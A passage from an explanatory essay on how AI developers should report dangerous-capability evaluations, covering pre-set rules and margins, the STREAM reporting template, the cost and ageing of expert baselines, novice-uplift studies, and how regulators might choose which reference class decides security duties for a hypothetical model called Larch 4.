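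The developer should set the other rules in advance too. Suppose Larch 4 would solve exactly 72% of the whole pool. On a new random sample of 100 tasks, it would have about a 29% chance of scoring below 70. If the developer could draw three new samples and report the lowest score, the chance would be about 64%. The entry prevents this by specifying that only the first run counts.

Few developers seem to set a margin in advance when they claim that two models are equally good. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 17 claims that a compressed model, which is cheaper to run, performs as well as the original. The claims came from research papers, model cards and suppliers' documents, and none appears to have been based on a numerical margin, set before testing, for how much worse the compressed model could be. The audit considers several of the claims very probably correct,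 but without a margin, the developer can decide after the test what counts as "as good".

### Reports that nobody reads

Long entries take time to read, and a developer may have dozens of tests to report. STREAM reduces the work with a three-page template, where developers can give details common to several tests just once. Most people will still read only the headline, so it should include the most relevant comparisons. For example, a developer could write, "Larch 4 solved 72 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting tasks. Specialists averaged 81 and novices 40. The score meets our threshold for extra security."

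The full entry is for the few people who check such claims, including regulators, journalists and rival developers. Other readers benefit from these checks, much as small investors benefit from audited accounts they never read.

Some details are too dangerous to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) recommends that public reports on biology tests describe the methods at a high level and include one example question, which developers can partly redact. STREAM lets developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

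### When experts are expensive or no longer useful

Expert baselines can be expensive. STREAM gives an example in which 15 experts each work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which costs up to $24,000 before bonuses and staff time. A leading developer can easily afford this, but a university group may not be able to. Longer tasks cost more. If each task takes a 40-hour week, the same 15 experts cost $120,000 and complete only one task each.

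The results may not stay useful for long. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight laboratories and found that the public benchmarks these laboratories commonly used had all saturated rapidly. Developers who replace a benchmark every year need new experts every year, and models may eventually outscore every expert the developers can find.

Developers could share the cost of one baseline for a common set of tasks, preferably from a public institute. An old baseline remains valid for the same tasks under the same conditions, provided the report gives its date. If no baseline is feasible, a panel of experts can say which scores would worry them and why, though their judgement is weaker evidence than a measurement.

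Once models outscore all the experts, it is more useful to test what people can do with a model's help. This requires novices, who are much easier to find than specialists, though it is hard to find a control group whose members haven't already learned from AI. NIST is working on guidance for tests of this kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requests comments on a draft until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

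### Several classes, one decision

The last objection is that reporting several reference classes can make a simple decision harder. Larch 4 is above two of the four possible thresholds based on other performers and below the other two, so someone who wanted to avoid the extra security could cite the comparison with specialists.

A developer can prevent this by saying in advance which comparison it will base its decision on and treating the others as background. It can also combine several kinds of evidence under a fixed rule that gives a yes or a no. In one of STREAM's examples, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is scoring above the experts' mean on two or more benchmarks, and another is raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

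When a legal duty applies to every developer, the regulator should choose the deciding class, much as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that it choose the reference model. Otherwise, two developers whose models both score 72 could have different duties because one used specialists and the other used the median model. However, a regulator's mistake affects everyone. If it chose the specialists' mean of 81, no developer would have to protect a model that scored 72, even if such a model could already help novices do something dangerous. The regulator should therefore explain its choice and set a date to review it. Developers should still report the other classes, because the mistake would be harder to notice without the novices' scores.
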